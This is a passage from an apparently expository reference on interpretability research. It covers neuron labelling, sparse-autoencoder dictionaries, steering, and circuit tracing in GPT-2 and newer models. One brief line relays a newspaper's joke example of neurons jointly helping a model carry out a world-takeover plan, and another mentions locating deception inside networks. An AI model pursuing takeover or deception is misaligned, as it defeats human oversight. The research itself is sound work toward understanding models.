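A label could fail because the neuron was polysemantic or because GPT-4 had missed what the neuron responded to. In a summary with the same title, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and that scores rose when it generated counterexamples and revised its labels. Some neurons might also represent a single concept that people have no word for. So the 1.7 per cent partly measured how well GPT-4 wrote labels, and was weak evidence that the other neurons were polysemantic.

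Passing was not very strong evidence either. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. On average, only 64 per cent of the texts that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only half of the texts that activated the neuron fitted the label. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and also fired for part of "Philadelphia".

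Ten excerpts are too few to catch such mistakes. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only for "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a hundred contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. The random excerpts would therefore usually not reveal the error, and the label could get a perfect score.

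Even an accurate label might not reveal what a neuron does for the network. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The label "full stops" would fit whether the neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter or adds one to a count of sentences.

Huang and colleagues looked for such roles with activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a single neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about 1999 should change the answer to 2000. The researchers found no evidence that the labelled neurons had such effects. The test is demanding, because many neurons could encode the year together, and changing one might then make little difference. But the result shows that a high-scoring label isn't enough to identify the neuron that controls an answer.

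### One V shape instead of cats and cars

One way to handle a neuron with several meanings is to give it several labels. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that activate a neuron into groups and looks for the best description of each group. This approach would presumably give the cat-and-car neuron three labels.

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on both the 2020 and the 2023 projects, published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of AI models. He had looked again at the pictures that excited neuron 4e:55 and decided within seconds that it was a V-shape neuron. A cat's face tapers to a point, as does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also excite the neuron, while round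 shapes inhibit it.

The pool table is useful evidence, because nobody who thought the neuron responded to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs would have expected it. The evidence would be stronger if Cammarata had predicted the pool table before seeing the neuron fire for it. Someone who prefers the older account can add pool tables and trains to the list, but they will have to keep adding to it with every new picture.

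But the V shape doesn't explain everything about the neuron. It is unclear why the images that Olah and colleagues generated contained whiskers and fur if the neuron detected only V shapes. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape. This account is easier to reconcile with the whiskers. One could test it further by measuring the neuron's response to plain drawn Vs and to cats' faces with the outline rounded off.

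Cammarata thinks such neurons arise through a process he calls recursive generalization. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes his example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The meanings share the neuron because each grew out of the one before, whereas under superposition they would be unrelated.

Both accounts predict neurons with surprising combinations of meanings, but differ on how these arise. If Cammarata is right about the "iy" neuron, copies of the model saved during training should show it responding first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to the full phrase, an order that superposition gives no reason to expect.

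Some neurons follow a pattern even though the pieces of text they fire for look unrelated. Cammarata found a neuron that fired for "pr", for some encoded web addresses, and for some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali explained why the neuron fired for that text too.

But a link between examples is also easy to find after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests that the link could be manufacture in Italy. A clever reader could probably find some link for a random list of the same length. We can test whether the link is real by checking if it predicts the neuron's response to things that weren't on the list, such as an Italian coffee machine and a German one.

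### Counting poles

Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons and found that about 70 per cent had just one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance alone could shift the figure by about four percentage points either way.

For Qwen3-32B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he counted poles instead of neurons. A neuron's two poles are the positive and negative ends of its output range, and each may respond to something different. The neuron described at the start of this reference has no negative outputs because it turns negative sums into zero. A neuron in Qwen3-32B computes two sums, passes the first through a fixed rule and multiplies the result by the second. If the first sum is 2, the rule turns it into about 1.76, so the neuron outputs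 about 5.3 when the second sum is 3 and about −5.3 when it is −3.

Cammarata reported that roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, in audits he called preliminary. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. He reported similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, but left the details to a technical paper. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* noted that this paper had not yet appeared, and nobody had yet peer-reviewed the work.

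As thezvi points out, the figures of 1.7 per cent in 2023 and 90 per cent in 2026 are not like-for-like measures of how many neurons researchers could explain. They come from different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. A neuron that fires positively for one thing and negatively for another adds two successes to the count of poles, even though the neuron as a whole has two functions.

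The figures of 1.7 and 70 per cent come from the same network but from different tests. In 2023, a neuron passed if a short label predicted its activations well enough. In 2026, it passed if Cammarata judged that it had one main meaning, with some allowance for offshoots and weak activations. The "iy" neuron might pass the second test and fail the first, because nobody given only the label "iy" would predict a response to "do it yourself". Running the 2023 scoring on the new labels for the same 500 neurons would show how much of the improvement is real.

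According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thought that Cammarata defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic. The "iy" neuron shows why the definition matters. Each step in its history is short, but the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" have nothing obvious in common. If a researcher counts any chain of short steps as a single meaning, very few neurons will have more than one meaning.

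A defender can answer that the grouping reflects how the network uses the meanings. Cammarata suggests treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network may handle them alike. That could well be true, but showing it requires looking at what later layers do with the neuron's output, not just at the texts that activate it.

Even if each neuron responded to only one thing, the model would still have superposition. Each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers has 25,600 neurons, and all of them add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, that is only 5,120 numbers wide. At most 5,120 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' contributions must overlap. If Cammarata's results hold up, the main benefit is that researchers could study neurons directly, without first training a second network, such as a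 sparse autoencoder, to untangle them.

### Deleting the cat neurons

It would be convenient if the neurons that are easiest to label were also the ones that mattered most. Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They measured how selective each neuron in an image-recognition network was for one class of object, with the index

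(*m* − *o*) / (*m* + *o*)

where *m* is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and *o* its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6, and one that fires only for cats scores 1. They then deleted neurons and measured how much worse the network became at classifying images. A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to the damage. Deleting neurons that clearly responded to cats, say, did no more harm on the whole than deleting ones that responded to a confusing mixture.

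The experiment fits Cammarata's view better than it may seem to. A neuron that detected a shape found in most classes of object would score low on this index, so some of the "confusing" neurons may have had a single meaning that was not the name of an object. That makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't let us tell from a neuron's label how much the network depends on that neuron.

Bolei Zhou and colleagues qualified the finding later in 2018, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that selectivity hardly predicts how deleting a neuron affects overall accuracy. But they found that deleting a single neuron could badly damage accuracy on a few individual classes, and that selectivity helped predict this damage. A cat neuron may matter a good deal for recognising cats while having very little effect on average accuracy over a thousand classes.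 So a label can be a useful hint about a neuron's role if we first specify which behaviour we are trying to explain.

### Harmless neurons in combination

Nanda's other worry would remain even if every label were correct. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. In the newspaper's deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could help carry out a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list with one entry per neuron has no entry for that pair. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups, so nobody could label the combinations one by one. Head Topics reports that Nanda wants researchers to explain how neurons connect to form circuits.

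Cammarata's essay already contained a partial answer. He compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each part you solve narrows the possibilities for the rest. If several labelled neurons feed an unknown one, they limit what it could be detecting, as do the neurons that use its output. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to search for something like deception in a mass of unlabelled neurons. He expects deception to consist of smaller building blocks whose details nobody will know without looking.

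That is a good reason to label more neurons, and it would also help with studying circuits. If two neurons have one meaning each, the connection between them has only one interpretation to check, whereas Olah and colleagues faced 25. But a crossword's answers constrain one another only because the solver can see where they cross, which a list of answers doesn't show. Cammarata's argument therefore relies on the network's connections, and so on its organisation, as well as on its labels. He and Nanda agree more than the public argument suggests. Hyperdimensional quotes Cammarata as saying that he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", and that what a neuron lets through matters more than what it detects.

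Answers that fit together can also be wrong. On the day of the 1996 American presidential election, the *New York Times* printed a crossword in which either CLINTON or BOB DOLE fitted as the winner's name, because every crossing clue had two good answers. The clue about a black Halloween animal, for example, worked with either CAT or BAT. A solver could fill the grid without a conflict and still name the wrong winner. Similarly, two sets of labels might each be consistent throughout a network. To choose between them, researchers would need an experiment whose result depended on which set was correct.

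If Cammarata's approach succeeded completely, researchers would have a correct label for every pole in Kimi K3. They could look up which properties of a text its neurons respond to, and see which neurons fired for only one of two prompts. That would help them greatly in choosing what to ablate or patch. But they still wouldn't know which of those differences changed the answer, or whether the model used the full-stop neuron to capitalise words or to count sentences. They would also have no labels for the attention heads. The small transformer that continues A B C A B with C has only attention heads, so a complete list of its labelled neurons would be empty.

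## Feature dictionaries from trained and untrained networks

Attention heads and neurons both add their output to the residual stream, so researchers can cover both by using a sparse autoencoder to list the features in that stream. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to the neurons of a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the same title, they decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which the summary recommends as better units of analysis than neurons.

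### Building a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes how much of each dictionary entry the current activations contain, and the decoder adds up the entries in those amounts:

*z* = max(0, *Wh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

As before, *h* is the activations, *z* is the amounts, and *ĥ* is the copy. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to reduce the copy's squared error plus the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the amounts.

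Suppose a layer has only two activations, one that tracks blue things and one that tracks squares. The dictionary has three entries: blue (1, 0), square (0, 1) and blue square (0.6, 0.8). After training, the encoder might compute

*z*₁ = max(0, *h*₁ − *h*₂)

*z*₂ = max(0, *h*₂ − 1.5*h*₁)

*z*₃ = max(0, 2*h*₁ + 1.5*h*₂ − 7)

If the activations are (3, 4), the first two amounts are 0 and the third is 5. The decoder multiplies (0.6, 0.8) by 5 and gets (3, 4) back, so the error is zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5. Using 3 of blue and 4 of square would also reproduce the activations exactly, but the penalty would be 0.7, so training tends toward the single entry. If the activations are (3, 0), only the blue entry is active.

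Training could reduce the penalty by making the entries very long and the amounts tiny, so researchers fix every entry's length at 1. The penalty also makes the amounts slightly too small. In the example, the total falls from 0.5 to 0.4975 if the third amount is 4.95 rather than 5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this problem by dropping the penalty, keeping only a fixed number of the largest amounts and setting the rest to zero. Researchers call this variant TopK.

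The dictionaries grew quickly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Its largest dictionary, trained on the model's middle layer, had 34 million entries, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. The useful inventories were smaller, because some entries never fire. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million entries for Claude were alive, and that 7 per cent of their own were dead, meaning they did not fire for 10 million tokens.

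### The same tool on random weights

A language model can label and score these entries much as GPT-4 labelled neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores would be lower for networks that had learned nothing. They used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

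In one version of each model, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each block of weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the numbers the model first uses to represent each token. They also used the Pythia models as they were before training began. As a control that ought to fail, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so "cat" in one sentence had nothing in common with "cat" in the next.

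For each version, Heap and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on several layers, with 64 times as many entries as activations and 32 entries active at a time. They sampled 100 entries from each dictionary. A Llama model with 70 billion weights described each entry from the texts that activated it. The model then read excerpts with certain words marked and used the description to judge which markings were correct. The score is the chance that a correctly marked excerpt ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

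In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random networks scored worse in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The dictionaries also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks broadly equally well.

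The entries from the random networks show how this could happen. One fired for "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another fired for "trainers" whether the text was about gaming coaches or running shoes. The Llama model described it partly as nouns for people who train others, which doesn't fit the shoes. In an untrained network, every "trainers" starts out as the same list of numbers, so an entry can pick out the word without the network having learned what it means. In the control, a word's numbers changed each time it appeared, so no entry could do this.

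Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses about where the structure comes from. Language may already be in superposition when it enters the network, and random weights may largely preserve it. If the incoming activations are a sum of a few features, *h* = *Dz*, then multiplying by any matrix *M* gives

*Mh* = (*MD*)*z*

The features' directions change, but the same few features are present in the same amounts. The other hypothesis is that random networks amplify this structure or even create it. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and noise through random two-layer networks. The sparse data were initially much easier than the noise to describe with a few dictionary entries, but the difference nearly disappeared after they passed through the network. Heap and colleagues found some support for each hypothesis and did not decide between them.

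### What the shared score leaves unexplained

If an untrained network scores just as well, a high score for a feature dictionary can't show what training gave the network. Similarly, syphilis couldn't explain why Smith rather than Doe had paresis, because both had syphilis. A high score also doesn't rule out the possibility that the features come from the text and the network's design.

A defender can reply that a random network does compute something, at least by carrying forward which word occurred, and that the dictionary may describe this correctly. Heap and colleagues allow for this, and they do not claim that the dictionaries of trained models contain nothing more than those of random ones. The score still measures whether a description predicts when an entry fires, and it is misleading only when somebody treats it as evidence of a learned mechanism.

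They found a difference when they measured how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of the activation that falls on one token. An entry that fires for a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight has log 8, or about 2.1. In the random networks the entropy was low, and it did not rise from layer to layer as it did in the trained ones. High entropy alone proves little, since the control had it throughout. But only the trained networks had entries that fired for many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Heap and colleagues think such entries reflect learned meanings, though they call entropy only an indirect measure of how abstract a feature is.

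### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two dictionaries trained on the same network would list the same features, as two people who took Hesiod's wagon apart would presumably list the same hundred timbers. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries each on one layer of a Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. Only the random seed, which set the initial weights, differed.

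The researchers paired each entry in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted an entry as shared if the encoder and the decoder gave the same pairing, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, the figure was 30 per cent.

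Some of the unshared entries were meaningful. One, which had no counterpart in the other dictionary, fired for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the entries in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

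Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that some entries recur across dictionaries far more consistently than others. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each entry, counted how many of the other dictionaries contained a close match. About half of the entries had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth had one in at most 5 per cent.

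The stable entries also contributed more to the copy and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable entries fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one, but this still did much less damage than removing the stable ones. Unstable entries more often responded to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words.

The unstable entries pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the space of activations each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. Their dictionaries found the other 80 nearly every time, but an entry for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. This shows that confining many features to a few dimensions can produce unstable entries, but not that it produces all of those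 in GPT-2.

Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable entries fell sharply. Automatic descriptions could still score well on this network, so stability distinguished the trained network from the untrained one more reliably than the scores would have. That makes stability a useful test, but the result depends on the type of dictionary as well as on the network. Dictionaries trained with the original penalty had almost no unstable entries even on the trained GPT-2. At a similar level of sparsity, they also reproduced the activations less accurately, capturing 83 per cent of the variation rather than 89.

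The features in a dictionary depend on its size as well as the random seed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 entries. By "canonical" they mean a list that is unique, complete and made of features that can't be broken down further. When they added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction of the network's activations because they carried information the smaller one lacked. For example, the 1,536-entry dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-entry dictionary.

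Other entries in the larger dictionaries seemed to be combinations of simpler features. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, and use two at a time. A larger dictionary can have an entry for each of the nine combinations, such as blue square, and use only one at a time. The penalty favours the larger dictionary even if the network handles colour and shape separately, as in the numerical example above.

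Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a dictionary. It split the entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the parts captured only 55 per cent of the variation in the entries. It is also unclear whether GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts or whether they are just a convenient way to describe it.

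The two requirements, an accurate copy and few active entries, therefore don't determine a single list. A researcher may prefer the larger dictionary for studying how a model handles Einstein and the smaller one for studying how it handles scientists in general. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

### What the copy leaves out

One way to check whether a dictionary is complete is to replace the model's activations with the copy and see how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the share of performance recovered,

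(*L*₀ − *L*ᶜ) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

where *L* is the model's normal prediction error, *L*ᶜ its error with the copy and *L*₀ its error when all the activations are set to zero. For the GPT-4 dictionary this was 98.2 per cent, which sounds nearly complete.

Gao and colleagues distrust the figure because setting the activations to zero does so much damage that even a poor copy looks good by comparison. With invented numbers, if the normal error is 2 and zeros raise it to 12, a copy that raises it to 2.18 recovers 98.2 per cent. But reducing a language model's error by even that small an amount takes a lot of computing power. With the copy in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. So the 16 million entries left out something in that one layer that was important for predicting text.

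The share recovered grows slowly as the list gets longer. In the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared, it rose from 91.5 per cent with 768 entries to 98.0 per cent with 98,304. Gao and colleagues suspect that part of the remaining error comes from noise or another kind of structure that no number of entries would capture well.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has the right entries either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, every kind captured about 71 per cent of the variation. But TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all common ones. When all the features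 were equally common, TopK found almost all of them and the others found almost none. The true features behind real activations are unknown, so a researcher who measured only reconstruction quality could not have told these cases apart.

### Turning a feature up

The best defence of feature dictionaries is that researchers can test the entries by experiment. In a method called steering, they add an entry's direction to a model's activations and observe the effect. Templeton and colleagues report that steering with features from Claude 3 Sonnet changes the model's behaviour in ways that fit the features' descriptions. Anthropic also briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which kept bringing conversations round to the bridge.

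Some features are also hard to explain unless the network learned them. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, but found features that responded to the same thing in images as well as text, and to the same idea in several languages. This is better evidence of learning than an average score, because it concerns particular features and could not happen if those features only picked out words.

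The names of such features can still mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* praises the steering experiments but warns that people name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly. The commenter writes that most text that activates the Golden Gate feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Turning the feature far up tests its strongest activations and may reveal little about the weaker ones.

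Korznikov and colleagues challenged the causal evidence more directly. They kept the trained network and randomized part of the dictionary, whereas Heap and colleagues had used random networks. Korznikov's team fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's in another. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

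For the causal test, the researchers gave a model a statement such as "Paris is in France" and copied in selected feature activations from a run on a statement about Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The mildly restricted dictionary scored 0.73 on this test and the ordinary one 0.72. The restricted dictionary's feature descriptions scored nearly as well as the ordinary one's, at 0.88 against 0.90.

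I don't think this shows that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training moves it towards. In the main model Korznikov and colleagues used, each entry has 2,304 numbers, and two random directions of that length typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the mildly restricted entries had plenty of room to learn. The dictionaries with fully fixed parts did worse. Their editing scores were roughly 0.6, and they captured about 60 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary dictionary. A score of 0.6 is still high for a dictionary with untrained directions, perhaps partly because the test itself uses training to choose which amounts to copy. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not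 of sparse autoencoders in general, and they did not try crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several sets of activations at once.

A successful edit also doesn't establish what role a feature plays. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the same effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Golden Gate Claude might talk about the bridge because the feature normally registers that the text has mentioned the bridge, or because the feature normally prompts the model to name it. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the proposed role first and then work out what else should change. If the feature only registers mentions, blanking it should make the model worse at answering questions about the bridge when the text has already named it, but should not stop the model from listing the bridge among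 the sights of San Francisco. Such predictions depend on the feature's inputs and outputs, which is one reason researchers connect features into circuits.

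## Two circuits traced in language models

A circuit shows how components act on one another, which a feature dictionary leaves out. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one of the best-known circuits in GPT-2 small, a smaller version of the model whose neurons GPT-4 later labelled. They wanted to know how it comes to prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

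Wang and colleagues filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. In each sentence, the right answer is the name that occurs only once. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and they subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its logit, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

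### How GPT-2 small gets from John to Mary

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they called path patching. They took one head's activation from a similar sentence with three unrelated names and substituted it only along the direct paths to the output. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head was helping to choose the right name. They then searched in the same way for heads that affected those heads. Path patching is more selective than ordinary activation patching, which changes everything downstream of a head.

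The researchers found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. The flow of information starts with previous token heads. At "and", the token after the first "John", these heads record that the previous token was "John".

At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads serve the same function, but they attend to "and", which carries information about the first "John".

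S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) work at the final word, "to". They attend mostly to the second "John" and bring over the information that the earlier heads left there. This makes the next class of heads attend less to both Johns.

Those heads, called name movers, attend to names earlier in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. With John suppressed, they attend mostly to Mary. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately by calculating what a name mover would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

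Two negative name movers instead lower the logit of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers take over if the ordinary ones stop working. When the researchers disabled all the ordinary name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

Two attention heads can both be called induction heads and still play different roles. In the small transformer described at the start of this reference, an induction head continues a repeated sequence, so after the second "John" it would make "and" more likely as the next word. In the name circuit, other heads use the output of the induction heads to find where the first "John" was.

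Wang and colleagues also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the name itself, "John", or the position of the first "John". Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences where the position information differed caused at least 88 per cent of the drop they had seen from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8 per cent. The results would have been reversed if the heads passed on the name, so they pass on mainly the position.

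### Three tests of the circuit

To run a circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every other head with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. They wrote *F*(*C*) for the average logit difference that the circuit *C* then produced, and *F*(*M*) for that of the whole model. Their first test, faithfulness, requires this gap to be small:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

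The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still omit half the mechanism. Suppose that a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which would be enough, and a researcher finds only one. The circuit then performs as well as the model. But if the researcher removes that route from both, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still works. The second test, completeness, looks for such cases. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, this gap should be small:

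|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

where ∖ means "without". A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody could try them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gaps were small. They then built up subsets one component at a time, choosing each to widen the gap as much as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. With those components gone, the circuit and the model behaved quite differently, so the account was incomplete. The subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the heads in them had in common.

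The third test, minimality, requires every component *v* to make a difference once some other set *K* is gone:

|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

The set *K* matters because, when two routes are duplicates, removing one changes nothing until the other is also removed. Every component passed, but for some, the effect of removing them was only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

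Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative name movers and fewer of some other heads. The simpler circuit was about as faithful. It was less complete in tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Faithfulness therefore can't single out one circuit, as a much smaller network will show exactly.

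The account also leaves out the layers of neurons. Disabling any single layer after the first did little harm, but disabling all the later layers together left the network unable to do the task.

Still, the circuit led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 per cent of the time. This happened only 0.4 per cent of the time when the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that somebody could have thought of this test without the circuit. The result does count against the idea that the model reliably identifies the giver and the receiver.

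### Different ablations, different questions

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the positions the circuit specifies, the typical score rose well above 100 per cent. The circuit gave the right answer, "Mary", a larger advantage than the full model does, so the connections it omits must on balance reduce that advantage. Scores were lower when they used activations from one random sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every position in the text.

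The percentage even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50 and 200, which average 125 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method.

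Miller and colleagues found that the name circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because GPT-2 small gets some sentences right and others wrong. An average over all the sentences can't show why the model succeeds on one rather than another.

Some of the choices have no correct option, because each ablation tests something different. Replacing a head's activation with its average removes what varies between sentences, such as which name comes next, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Setting the activation to zero removes both. According to Miller and colleagues, researchers should use zeros if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and averages if they only want to know how the model picks the name.

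The name circuit explains why GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but not why it gives a name a higher probability than "the" or "her". The second contrast isn't trivial, because the right name's average probability was only 49 per cent. The wrong name usually gets very little, so about half the probability must go to other words.

Miller and colleagues confirmed the point on a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit therefore depends on the ablation method, even though the program is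 fully known.

### The same steps in other models

If each circuit held only for one task in one model, researchers would have to start again for every new task or model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the name circuit again in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the original model. They then gave GPT-2 medium a different task, in which it reads a list of three objects and their colours, say a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of the pencil.

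Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either task, 25 mattered for both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and others copy a word to the output. But the repetition marks the word to avoid in the name task, while in the colour task it helps the copying heads find the word to choose. The two tasks use different heads for this step between detecting and copying. In the colour task, three heads gather information from the question. When Merullo and colleagues blocked them from reading the question, accuracy fell from about 50 per cent to 35 per cent, close to the accuracy of guessing among three colours. Blocking random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

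GPT-2 medium did poorly on the colour task, and its inhibition heads sent a signal too noisy to help. Merullo and colleagues raised its accuracy from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent by adjusting four heads so that the circuit behaved more like the name circuit. This improvement supports their account better than the overlap in heads does, because two tasks could share heads without using them in the same way. The reuse has limits, since in GPT-2 small another group's circuit for picking a year later than a given year shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

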